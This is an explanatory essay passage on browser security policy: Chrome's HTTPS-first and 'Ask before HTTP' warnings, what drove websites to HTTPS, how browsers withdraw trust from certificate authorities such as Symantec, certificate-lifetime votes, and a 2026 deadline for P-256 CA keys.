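Chrome first dealt with connections that used HTTP unnecessarily. From 2021 it tried HTTPS first when a user typed an address without "http://" or "https://". In May 2023, *Intent to Ship* (Thompson, 2023) announced that Chrome would do the same for all navigations, quickly falling back to HTTP if the attempt failed. Neowin's *Google says Chrome is about to get a lot more secure* reported that this included links beginning with "http://". An old link to a site that had since adopted HTTPS would now lead to the secure version without any action by the user or the link's author.

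However, automatic upgrades do little against an active attacker. If the rogue hotspot blocks the HTTPS connection, Chrome falls back to HTTP, which the attacker can intercept. The permission setting protects against this by making Chrome ask the user before it falls back.

In 2014, Alex Gaynor asked whether HTTP pages would eventually get an interstitial (a full-page warning). Palmer answered that Chrome had no current plan for one. He wrote that it might make sense once a huge percentage of page views were secure, but "I kind of doubt that it will be a good idea".

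The permission setting had been optional since 2022. Google scheduled it to become the default in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing protection. Google turned it on by default for everyone else in Chrome 154, released on 22 September 2026, as the Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October, Google announced that the change had reached all users.

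Suppose a user clicks an "http://" link to a local choir's website, which doesn't support HTTPS. Chrome tries HTTPS first and fails. If it detects that HTTP may work, it warns the user that the site does not support a secure connection and that attackers could see or change what the user sends and receives. The user can go back or continue to the site. Oberoi (2026) adds in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that the warning includes tips for making the visit safer.

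If the user continues, Chrome remembers the choice for 15 days and restarts the count at each new visit. Someone who checks the choir's rehearsal times each week may therefore see the warning only once. But if the link had begun with "https://", Chrome would have shown an ordinary network error without trying HTTP. Chrome does the same for sites that have told browsers to use only HTTPS, as Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* explains.

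### How many warnings people see

About 1 in 50 navigations still used HTTP when Google was planning this change. If Chrome warned about each one, a person who opened 100 pages a day would see two warnings a day, probably mostly for the same few sites. The user would soon learn to click "Continue" without reading, even when an attacker was present.

Chrome reduces the number of warnings by exempting private addresses and remembering sites the user has already visited. If six of those 14 visits go to the user's home router and the office intranet, seven to the choir's site, and one to a site the user has never seen, the user sees two warnings in the first week. One appears on the first visit to the choir's site and the other on the visit to the unfamiliar site. If the next week is similar, only the new unfamiliar site causes a warning.

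The exemption for private addresses matters more on Linux than on Windows. Thompson and colleagues found that 84% of navigations on Linux used HTTPS, but the share rose to nearly 97% when they excluded private sites. On Windows it rose from 95% to 98%. Without the exemption, developers and people on company networks would have seen most of the extra warnings, because they often open private addresses.

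Google turned the setting on for a small percentage of users in Chrome 141 to check that they wouldn't see too many warnings. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Warnings seem to have become even rarer by the full launch. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early rollout data in which nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and less than 1% saw three or more. Warnings were rarer still on mobile. Google had predicted a fall, partly because it had contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP navigations and expected them to switch to HTTPS before the launch.

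These figures show that the warnings are rare, which should help reduce fatigue. But they do not measure how many people read a warning and turned back, so they are not evidence that the warning changes what users do.

Both ways of reducing the number of warnings also remove some protection. If the user approves the choir's site at home and opens it the next day in the café, Chrome does not warn again, although the café's network may be much more dangerous. HTTP connections to private addresses carry less risk because only an attacker on the same local network can interfere with them, but Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they can still be risky.

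### Sites that have trouble leaving HTTP

The owner of a router or an office printer often can't get a trusted certificate for it. Thousands of networks use the address 192.168.0.1 for different devices, so no CA can establish who owns that address. The 2018 label still covered internal sites, but the permission warning excludes them by default. Web developers also don't see the warning when they test pages on their own machines or on local names such as "staging.local".

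Some manufacturers of such devices host a setup page at a public address that sends commands to the device in the customer's home, which only accepts HTTP. If the page was served over HTTPS, the browser used to block these commands as mixed content, so the manufacturer had to keep the page on HTTP. Chrome now lets an HTTPS page send the commands once the user grants it permission to access the local network, so the manufacturer can move the page to HTTPS.

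Companies with other HTTP sites can add them to a list so that their staff don't see the warning there. They can make Chrome warn about private sites too, or prevent staff from turning the warnings off. Chrome kept the setting of any individual user who had already turned the feature on or off.

Some owners may be surprised that their sites cause warnings, because the sites already use HTTPS. Chromium gives the example of a site at www.example.com whose owner never set up HTTPS for the shorter address, example.com. Visitors who type the shorter address go through an HTTP redirect, and Chrome now warns them first. A chain with several insecure redirects can cause several warnings. Fixing the problem may require help from the company that forwards the domain. Thompson and colleagues found that moving to HTTPS wasn't especially hard for many of the organisations they contacted, which had simply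 not given it attention.

Bukanov's old pages are now a little easier to move to HTTPS than they were in 2014. Since 2020, Chrome has tried to load insecure images and similar passive content over HTTPS when they appear on an HTTPS page. It doesn't do this for embedded frames like the ones that held his YouTube videos, so somebody still has to correct those links, which won't happen on a site with no active owner. Palmer told the sceptics in 2014 that they could keep their static pages on HTTP. They still can, but new visitors using Chrome must now accept the risk before they see the page.

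## Which pressures moved websites to HTTPS

In the 2010s, website owners faced at least nine pressures to adopt HTTPS, including Chrome's labels and Let's Encrypt's free certificates. Several overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much of the move to HTTPS the browser makers caused.

### How fast HTTPS spread

Roughly 30 to 45% of Chrome navigations used HTTPS in 2015, and 95 to 99% did around 2020, according to Thompson and colleagues. The share has barely changed since.

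Firefox's history looks similar. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun et al., 2025) found that under 30% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS in 2014, and that the share doubled between 2016 and 2019. The paper's long-run series then flattens at a little over 80%, but it undercounts HTTPS. A newer measurement from early 2025 put the share at 92%. Another 5.5% of page loads went to local addresses such as home routers, and 2.4% used HTTP on the public web.

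Most of the rise in HTTPS had to come from websites rather than from browsers upgrading connections themselves. In the 2025 data, 90.4% of page loads had an HTTPS address from the start, and upgrades of every kind added only 1.7 points.

### Why page loads and websites give different shares

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that in February 2017 more than half of desktop browsing used HTTPS, but only about 10% of Alexa's top million sites used it by default, meaning they redirected HTTP visitors to HTTPS.

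The figures differ so much because a few sites receive most of the visits. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of browsing habits over several years, found that only about 13% of domains had even partly adopted HTTPS by June 2016. The 20 largest domains carried around 85% of all HTTPS data, and Google and Facebook alone carried 65%. YouTube's switch in 2014 moved a great deal of traffic to HTTPS, although it was only one website.

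Page-load figures also depend on what counts as a page load. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people search Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine HTTP results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is secure. Bob uses the back button and reloads Google before each result, so half of his 18 are. Sites like Facebook swap in new content without loading a new page. When the researchers counted those swaps as page loads, the HTTPS share in desktop Chrome rose by about 20 percentage points.

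Counts of websites also depend on how HTTPS use is defined. In the same month, 40% of Alexa's top million sites supported HTTPS in some form, four times as many as used it by default.

The gap between the two kinds of count has narrowed but not closed. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found that 658,038 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded to his crawler (80%) redirected visitors to HTTPS, up from 62,043 in August 2015. HTTP Archive's *Security*, which uses a different crawl, reports that 97.3% of mobile home pages used HTTPS in 2025. The share of individual requests was higher, at 98.8%, because even an HTTP page often loads fonts or advertisements from large companies that use HTTPS.

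### The other pressures

Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, which began in June 2013, probably sped up a move to HTTPS that was already under way. Gmail had made HTTPS its default in January 2010 and Twitter in February 2012, and the founders of Let's Encrypt had joined forces a month before the first disclosures. The disclosures gave large companies a reason to encrypt all their traffic and users a reason to ask for it. YouTube moved to HTTPS in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015.

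In August 2014 Google began to use HTTPS as "a very lightweight signal" when it ranked search results. A shop that got most of its customers through Google could now lose some to a competitor with HTTPS. The change didn't break any sites, but such a small advantage was unlikely to persuade many owners to pay for a certificate and fix their mixed content. A year later, under 7% of the sites that responded to Helme's crawler redirected to HTTPS.

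Some of the features that browser makers reserved for HTTPS pages were already in use on HTTP sites. In April 2016, Chrome 50 stopped giving HTTP pages the user's location, so a shop's "find your nearest branch" page would fail until the shop adopted HTTPS. This put strong pressure on sites that needed the feature, but none on a text-only blog.

HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP standardized in 2015, gave site owners an incentive to switch to HTTPS. It can send many files at once over a single connection. The standard allows it without encryption, but the main browsers support it only over HTTPS. Owners had long worried that encryption would slow their sites down, but now switching might well make them faster. By June 2026, 570,952 of the sites in Helme's crawl used HTTP/2. That figure doesn't show how many owners switched to get it, since hosts often turn it on for their customers.

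Advertising networks had to support HTTPS before many commercial sites could adopt it, because browsers block insecure scripts on an HTTPS page. *WhoTracks.Me* (2018), a study of online tracking, found that the share of sites with all their third-party content on HTTPS rose from 57% to 81% in about a year. All but 65 of 587 trackers increased their use of HTTPS. News sites lagged behind. Part of the rise must have come from advertising networks adding HTTPS support. But a site that adopts HTTPS also has to load its trackers over HTTPS, so the figures would have risen even if every advertising network had been ready years before.

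Hosting companies and content delivery networks, which serve pages on behalf of other sites, can switch many sites to HTTPS at once. Cloudflare began to offer HTTPS to all its customers towards the end of 2014. Report-To, an instruction that asks browsers to report errors, is a minor example of how much one company's default can do. In June 2026, 289,021 sites sent this instruction, and about 97% of them named Cloudflare as the recipient of the reports because, Helme explains, Cloudflare turns the feature on for its customers.

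In June 2015 the White House budget office required all US federal websites to use HTTPS, whether or not an agency saw any benefit. This had little direct effect on the web as a whole because there are few federal sites. Only one, nih.gov, was among the 100 popular sites that Felt and colleagues followed.

Google also tried persuasion. It published the HTTPS status of those 100 sites. Through a project called MOAR TLS, it looked for the main obstacles to HTTPS and tried to remove them (Schechter, *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, 2017).

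### What moved popular sites and what moved small ones

Felt and colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, combined usage reports from Chrome and Firefox with repeated scans of websites. Among 100 popular sites, the share that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Among the million sites on Alexa's list, the share with basic HTTPS support rose from 30% to 40% in ten months. The share that used HTTPS by default rose from 5% to either 10%, the figure in the paper's results, or 17%, the figure in its discussion.

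The researchers credited the growth of HTTPS among popular sites to public demand and to features that required HTTPS. For small sites, they credited Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. Several of the researchers had worked on the campaign for HTTPS, so their opinions are informed, but the study did not test these explanations. Their work on the campaign also gave them some reason to read steady growth as proof that it was working.

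Their forecasts were fairly accurate. They expected popular sites to be almost entirely on HTTPS within a year and a half, and The Parallax's *Primer* reported that 83% of the top 100 used it by default in the summer of 2018. They thought small sites would take five more years unless a tool, host or campaign led to a breakthrough. In March 2020, three years after the forecast, 528,498 sites in Helme's crawl redirected to HTTPS.

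Mirian and colleagues scanned Alexa's top million sites on 31 August 2017 and found that HTTPS worked on 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites and 45% of the rest. They then checked which site characteristics correlated with HTTPS.

They expected new sites to have it more often than old ones. To test this they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps in guessing another:

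I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here X is the year a site first appeared, Y is whether it supports HTTPS, and p(x,y) is the share of sites with each combination of the two. The result is 0 if a site's age doesn't help predict whether it supports HTTPS, and 1 if age predicts it perfectly. With popularity taken into account, the result was 0.07 or less for every method of estimating a site's age. Server software mattered even less. Sites whose software worked with Certbot, the automatic installer, were hardly more likely to support HTTPS than other sites.

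The hosting company strongly affected whether a less popular site had HTTPS. Among these sites, 80.6% of those on Cloudflare had working HTTPS, compared with 25.4% of those that ran their own servers and 23.8% of those at GoDaddy. To find out why, the researchers signed up with eight companies as small customers. Cloudflare turned on HTTPS automatically for free, while GoDaddy's cheapest plan did not offer it. The researchers estimated that 69% of less popular sites would have had HTTPS if the 20 largest hosts of such sites had moved all their customers to it.

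Cost seemed to matter too. When less popular sites changed certificate authority, 29% went to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of the popular ones.

These are correlations, and an owner who cares about security may choose Cloudflare for that reason. OVH also turned HTTPS on automatically, yet only 49% of its less popular sites had it, possibly because it did so only for new sites. Still, a free and automatic default at a large host is the best-supported explanation for why only some small sites moved to HTTPS.

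Almost all sites that adopted HTTPS kept it, so pressure had to work on each site only once. Of the sites whose certificates expired between August and December 2017, fewer than one in a thousand failed to get a new one, although most of the less popular sites renewed late.

### Following the same sites for three years

Tracking the same sites over time shows when they adopted HTTPS, which a one-day scan can't. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 domains that stayed in Alexa's top million throughout the study, and recorded which authority had issued each one's certificate. The table gives the number of these domains without TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses. The monthly rates are calculated from their counts.

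| Date | Sites without TLS | Average monthly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 2% |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 1% |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 4% |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 3% |

In a little over three years, two thirds of the sites without HTTPS had adopted it. By the end of that period, 30,229 of the 141,000 sites used Let's Encrypt, and these were presumably mostly sites that had just switched from HTTP.

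Many of the Let's Encrypt sites were not new to HTTPS. Aas and colleagues report that 75% of the long-lived popular sites on Let's Encrypt had earlier used a certificate from another authority. If that percentage held for the 30,229 sites, only about 7,600 of them came to HTTPS through Let's Encrypt, while the number of sites without HTTPS fell by nearly 42,000. The estimate is rough, because the paper applies the 75% to a group of 94,000 sites, a figure that doesn't match its own count. But even if every Let's Encrypt site had been new to HTTPS, other authorities would still have gained more than 11,000 sites overall. The commercial authority Comodo gained over 6,000 in the first four months of the table, when Let's Encrypt had barely opened.

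So for established, fairly popular sites, Let's Encrypt was often a cheaper source of certificates for sites that already had HTTPS. Across the web as a whole, though, most sites on Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS. Let's Encrypt may also have helped indirectly, if it led other companies to cut prices or give certificates away.

### Setting the dates against the curve

The next table shows where each pressure falls on Firefox's curve. The figures for December 2014 and January 2017 come from Cloudflare, and the others come from Kerschbaumer and colleagues and The Parallax.

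| Date | Pressure | Firefox page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | First Snowden disclosures | Under 30% |
| August 2014 | Google's ranking signal | About 30% |
| End of 2014 | Cloudflare offers HTTPS to all customers | 32% |
| 2015 | HTTP/2, federal mandate (June), Let's Encrypt opens (December) | Between 32% and 52% |
| April 2016 | Chrome limits location to HTTPS pages | Between 32% and 52% |
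| January 2017 | Chrome labels password and card pages | 52% |
| About 2017 to 2018 | Trackers and advertising networks move | Between 52% and 75% |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all HTTP pages | About 75% |

The early pressures, Snowden's disclosures and the ranking signal, cannot explain much of the change among small sites. Both had been public for well over a year by April 2016, when only 5% of Alexa's top million sites used HTTPS by default. They are a more plausible explanation for the large sites, several of which moved in 2014 and 2015.

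A purely American cause, such as the federal mandate, would not explain the growth of HTTPS in Japan and South Korea. In February 2017 the median Firefox user loaded 37% of pages over HTTPS in Japan and 33% in South Korea, compared with 67% in the United States. By early 2025 HTTPS carried 93.8% of page loads in Japan, 91.2% in South Korea and 96.4% in the United States. The two studies count slightly differently, but most of the gap had clearly closed. Browser changes and free certificates reached all three countries.

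Free certificates alone don't seem to have been enough for the sites that Aas and colleagues tracked. The slowest fall in their table came in Let's Encrypt's first full year. The fastest came in the period that began just after Chrome's first labels. That period ended before Chrome labelled every HTTP page, though site owners had had notice of that change since September 2016. One would expect this pattern if the labels worked.

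It is also what we would expect if they had very little effect. Hosts needed time to build Let's Encrypt into their services, and many were doing so in 2017. Trackers were moving to HTTPS in the same months. Many technologies also spread fastest when about half of their potential users have them, with or without a new push, because by then the tools are good and most people know someone who has adopted them.

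The pressures probably also depended on one another. The labels depended on free certificates, as a web developer warned the Chrome team in 2014, but owners who saw nothing wrong with HTTP had little interest in a free certificate. If a site moved only because it had both, we can't assign each a percentage of the move, since removing either would have prevented it.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of Chrome's warnings. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list free certificates, restricted features and search ranking as likely causes of the steep rise, but don't try to separate them. The 23% fall in visits to insecure password and card pages is the closest thing to a test, but there was no control group, because Google gave each label to all Chrome users and every HTTP site of a given kind faced it at about the same time. Messages to site owners are easier to study, because a researcher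 can write to some owners and not others. *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng and Li, 2019) describes an experiment that sent such messages to owners who had set up HTTPS badly. A similar experiment with the labels would have required Google to show them on a random selection of HTTP sites and compare how many labelled and unlabelled sites switched to HTTPS.

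## How browsers remove trust from certificate authorities

When a browser stops trusting the certificate authority (CA) that signed a site's certificate, it puts a full-page warning in front of the site. Site owners can't ignore this as they could Chrome's "Not secure" label, because pages with that label still loaded.

### How a removal works

Suppose a shop's website uses a certificate from a CA that Google has decided to drop from Chrome's root store. Once a visitor's copy of Chrome receives the updated list, the shop's certificate no longer leads to a trusted root, so Chrome shows the warning. The shop's server still works as before, but the shop and every other customer of that CA need certificates from another CA to get their Chrome visitors back.

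A browser maker can also keep the CA on the list but reject some of its certificates, such as those from before or after a certain date, those that depend on a weak type of key, or all those under one intermediate CA. Blocking an intermediate is useful in emergencies. In October 2026 Mozilla's *eMudhra*, a public incident record, reported a compromise of private keys at eMudhra, an Indian CA. According to Google, a security researcher had reported the problem, which affected eight intermediates. Browser makers have to act quickly because such a key can sign certificates for any website. In *Постквантовые сертификаты добрались до Firefox, но праздновать пока рано*, Antipov (2026) reports that Mozilla has protected users within three hours of an incident.

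Other removals allow time for planning. Emily Stark of the Chrome team has given a talk on how browser makers should handle changes that break sites, including whether to make them gradually or all at once. Google acted gradually against Symantec because Symantec was so large.

### The removal of Symantec

Symantec, better known for antivirus software, sold certificates under several brands, including Thawte and GeoTrust. In September 2015 Google discovered that Thawte had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec blamed internal testing and reported 23 such certificates. Google's staff found more within minutes by searching public records. Symantec then found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered.

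In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate company SSLMate, found more certificates that the domains' owners had not authorised, including some for example.com. That March, Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team reported Google's finding that Symantec had let at least four outside companies issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly. The number of suspect certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000.

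Symantec called Google's statements exaggerated and misleading, and said that only the 127 certificates were wrong. The figure of 30,000 instead counted certificates that the outside companies had helped to issue, and nobody could vouch for the checks behind them.

Google could not simply delete Symantec from the list. Sleevi cited Mozilla data showing that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, though he cautioned that a few very busy sites inflated the figure. He proposed that each new version of Chrome lower the maximum age of the Symantec certificates it accepted, from 33 months at first to nine. Chrome would also stop recognising Symantec's extended validation certificates for at least a year.

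Symantec objected that Google had singled it out when other large CAs had also made mistakes. In April it offered more outside audits and argued that big customers couldn't replace their certificates so quickly. Google instead proposed that another CA issue certificates for Symantec until Symantec had built new systems, and settled on this plan in July. In August Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, for $950 million and about 30% of DigiCert's shares.

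DigiCert took over issuance on 1 December 2017 and replaced customers' old certificates for free. In April 2018, Chrome 66 began rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Google started requiring Symantec to log its certificates publicly. In October 2018, Chrome 70 began rejecting all other certificates from Symantec's old systems. It exempted a few intermediate authorities that other companies, including Google and Apple, ran independently under Symantec's roots.

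Site owners thus had about 19 months from the first proposal to the last stage. In February 2018 the security engineer Arkadiy Tetelman scanned the million most popular sites and found 11,510 that Chrome 66 would block and 91,627 that Chrome 70 would block. Most of them replaced their certificates in time, but estimates of how many did not vary widely. Scott Helme, whose crawls also track HTTPS adoption, found 1,139 remaining in October. Mozilla estimated that month that well over 1% of the top million remained, roughly ten times Helme's count, and postponed its own final stage from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, released in December.

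### Public logs of certificates

Google had caught Symantec in 2015 through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers designed after an attack on the Dutch CA DigiNotar. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used one for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Before these logs existed, a domain's owner might never learn that a CA had issued a false certificate for it.

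Before a CA issues a certificate, it now sends a preliminary version to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate with too few.

A log must not be able to delete an entry quietly, so it stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The log computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each certificate and then combines the hashes in pairs:

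parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The log repeats this until a single hash remains, then signs it. If anyone changes or removes a certificate, that final hash changes. To prove that a certificate is among n entries, the log needs only about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

Google made logging compulsory in stages. Chrome required it for extended validation certificates from January 2015, for all Symantec certificates from June 2016, and for every certificate issued after April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018. Firefox began to enforce logging only in February 2025, when almost every CA was already logging certificates to satisfy Chrome and Safari.

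Somebody has to check the logs to find a false certificate. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025. Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina, although Windows did.

The timestamps have also made removals less disruptive. A dishonest CA can put a false date on its own certificates, as the Chinese CA WoSign did to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm. In 2016 browser makers withdrew trust from WoSign and from StartCom, the early supplier of free certificates, which WoSign had secretly bought. A CA cannot backdate a log's timestamp so easily. When Google lost confidence in Entrust in 2024, Chrome therefore rejected only the Entrust certificates with timestamps after 11 November. Entrust's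 customers could wait until their next renewal to switch without their sites breaking.

### Why key pinning failed

Chrome's developers had also tried to let sites protect themselves against bad CAs. The false DigiNotar certificate was discovered when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which contained a list of the keys that Google's sites were allowed to use. Public key pinning, which became a standard in 2015, offered similar protection to any site. A site could send browsers the hashes of certain keys and tell them to refuse, for a set time, any certificate chain that contained none of those keys.

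Pinning was optional for sites, but browsers enforced it strictly once a site turned it on. An owner who lost the pinned keys, or switched to a CA outside the list, locked out every returning visitor until the pins expired. The web design publication *Smashing Magazine* locked out its own readers this way in 2016 when it changed its certificate. An attacker who briefly took over a site could also pin it to their own key, so the real owner's certificate would no longer work.

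Few owners took the risk. In March 2016 the internet research company Netcraft found pinning on fewer than 0.1% of certificates. Chris Palmer, who had helped design the technique and had presented the plan to label HTTP pages, announced in October 2017 that Chrome would drop pinning. Chrome removed the feature in January 2019, and Firefox disabled it a year later.

Pinning and logging both addressed false certificates, but pinning relied on each site's owner to manage keys without mistakes. With logging, a few dozen CAs did most of the work, and they had specialist staff and would lose their business if they refused to do it.

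### Who decides how long a certificate lasts

CAs and browser makers write many of their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. A proposal passes only if two thirds of the CAs and more than half of the browser makers vote for it. The two groups disagreed for years about how long a certificate should last.

A long-lived certificate can remain valid after its information is out of date, for example if the domain has changed hands. Long lifetimes also delay other reforms, because browsers must either accept certificates issued under the old rules until they expire or break the sites that use them. Many CAs objected that shorter lifetimes would give customers who renewed by hand much more work and little extra security.

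In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but it failed that September because only 11 CAs voted for it, while 20 voted against and two abstained.

Five months later Apple announced that its products would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September 2020 with a lifetime over 398 days. Apple could impose this limit without a vote. CAs could still sell two-year certificates, but hardly any site would want one that failed on every iPhone. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the Forum then added it to its rules.

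The CA/Browser Forum approved the next cut to maximum certificate lifetimes in April 2025. Apple had proposed a gradual reduction to 47 days. All four voting browser makers and 25 CAs supported the proposal, five CAs abstained, and nobody voted against it.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | How the limit came about |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days | Forum vote in 2017 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's own rule, after the failed vote |
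| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | Forum vote in 2025 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | Same vote |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | Same vote |

The CAs may have changed their minds partly because automatic renewal had become common, with Let's Encrypt's 90-day certificates as the largest example. They also knew from what happened in 2020 that voting "no" might not stop the change, and Google had said in 2023 that it wanted a 90-day limit. By voting for Apple's proposal, the CAs at least got a schedule that stretched over four years.

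### The deadline for P-256

Chrome's newest rule gives far less notice. On 3 December 2026, Google announced a deadline of 15 March 2027 for CA keys based on P-256, only 102 days away. P-256 is an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that many digital signatures rely on. Chrome will continue to accept P-384, a larger curve of the same kind.

Hurst explains that Chrome will check the keys of the root and every intermediate, but not the site's own key. A little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key for the site itself, according to figures in AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). Those sites can keep their keys for now if nothing above them in the chain uses P-256. Private CAs that a company has added to Chrome for its own network are also exempt.

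CA keys are the more urgent problem because an attacker who breaks a site's key can impersonate only that site, while one who breaks a CA's key can impersonate any site, including those whose owners have switched to a CA with stronger keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, makes the general point that switching to stronger keys protects users only once no vulnerable key is still trusted. Site owners therefore cannot solve the problem by switching one by one, but a browser maker can solve it by changing its rules.

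Hurst downloaded the certificates of all the CAs in Chrome's programme and found 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the programme's 43 CA owners. He then used the public logs to count the website certificates issued under them, and found that these make up about 23% of all unexpired certificates. Chrome's estimate is about 25%.

Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, accounts for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points, and one of its intermediates accounts for most of that. Sectigo accounts for 5.8 points, SSL.com for 2.0, and the other five owners together for less than 0.1. Let's Encrypt is unaffected because its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-384.

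The amount of work also depends on which other intermediates each owner already has. SSL.com has 48 elliptic-curve intermediates with larger keys and only four with P-256, whereas all nine of Google Trust Services' elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, says choosing P-256 made sense at the time. Its signatures are smaller and faster to check, and experts expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and the larger curve at about the same time.

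With the shorter lifetimes, nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, so most owners will get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal and notice nothing. Many of Symantec's certificates had been valid for up to three years, which was one reason its removal took so long. But the CAs have to change their systems soon, because owners will have to replace early any certificate that outlasts the deadline. That includes a 90-day certificate that a P-256 CA signs after 15 December and a 200-day certificate signed on the day of the announcement, which runs until 21 June.

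Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date. AsiaOne reports that Mozilla is working with the CAs on alternatives. For now, Mozilla is changing how Firefox agrees on encryption keys with a server. According to Antipov, 52% of the connections that Firefox starts already use a hybrid method that includes post-quantum cryptography. If a server doesn't support that method, Firefox will now prefer P-384 to the smaller curves.

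### What the government warning left out

Google had been planning a slower transition. In March 2026 it set a 2029 target for its own move to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026). On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA called for a faster move the same day, and Google was one of eight technology companies that supported the call, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

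The government said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name an algorithm. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the NSA's accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In that guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521, and accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, an older type of key, as a stopgap. Because the government did not mention any advance in quantum computers, Valsorda also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

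The list could have a more ordinary explanation. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not call any of the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. Chrome's deadline is better evidence for Valsorda's reading, and it persuaded Hurst, who had been more cautious at first. Mozilla, which says it has no inside information, believes there has been a significant advance against at least one widely used system.

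On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for those standards, also expressed confidence in them but did not name the older algorithms at risk.

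The public therefore still doesn't know for certain which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, or who could carry one out. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also asks whether the NSA already knew. He warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down, and criticises the secrecy for leaving people to plan from rumours. For example, security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was "broken", but cryptographers also use that word for attacks nobody can yet afford. Cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that browser makers had done nothing to suggest they believed an attack was practical today.

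### The complaint about browser rule-making

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which CAs websites can use, though nobody elected them to do so. Their decisions can put a CA out of business and also bind site owners who have no vote in the CA/Browser Forum. Three of the four are large American companies with other commercial interests, and Google competes directly with the CAs it regulates.

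The European Union acted on a version of this complaint. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires browsers to recognise a special class of website certificates from providers that EU governments have approved. Supporters wanted public authorities to have a say in whom browsers trust. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that browser makers might have to keep trusting a CA after it had proved unsafe, and that a government could use such a CA to spy on web traffic. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have well-founded security concerns, as long as they notify the authorities.

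Defenders of the current system argue that somebody has to choose the list, and that browser makers have the best reason to choose well because a bad CA harms their users. The CAs' customers are site owners, who mostly want certificates to be cheap and convenient. In 2019 the CAs voted down a rule that every browser maker in the vote supported. The public can also inspect much of the process. Mozilla publishes its incident records, and outsiders such as Ayer have supplied important evidence.

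The P-256 deadline supports both sides. Google's own CA issued about two thirds of the affected certificates, which makes it hard to believe that Google writes rules to hurt competitors. But Google announced the rule a day after a warning whose technical basis is secret, so the other CAs and their customers have to comply without being able to judge whether 102 days was too short or too long. Users can't do much to hold Google to account either. In theory they could switch to a browser with a better root store, but very few people know that their browser has a root store.

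## Microsoft's 2002 security push and the Security Development Lifecycle

In 2001, two worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server software, Internet Information Server (IIS). Microsoft's business customers could see which product had failed and buy a different one, which gave them more power over Microsoft than browser users have over Google.

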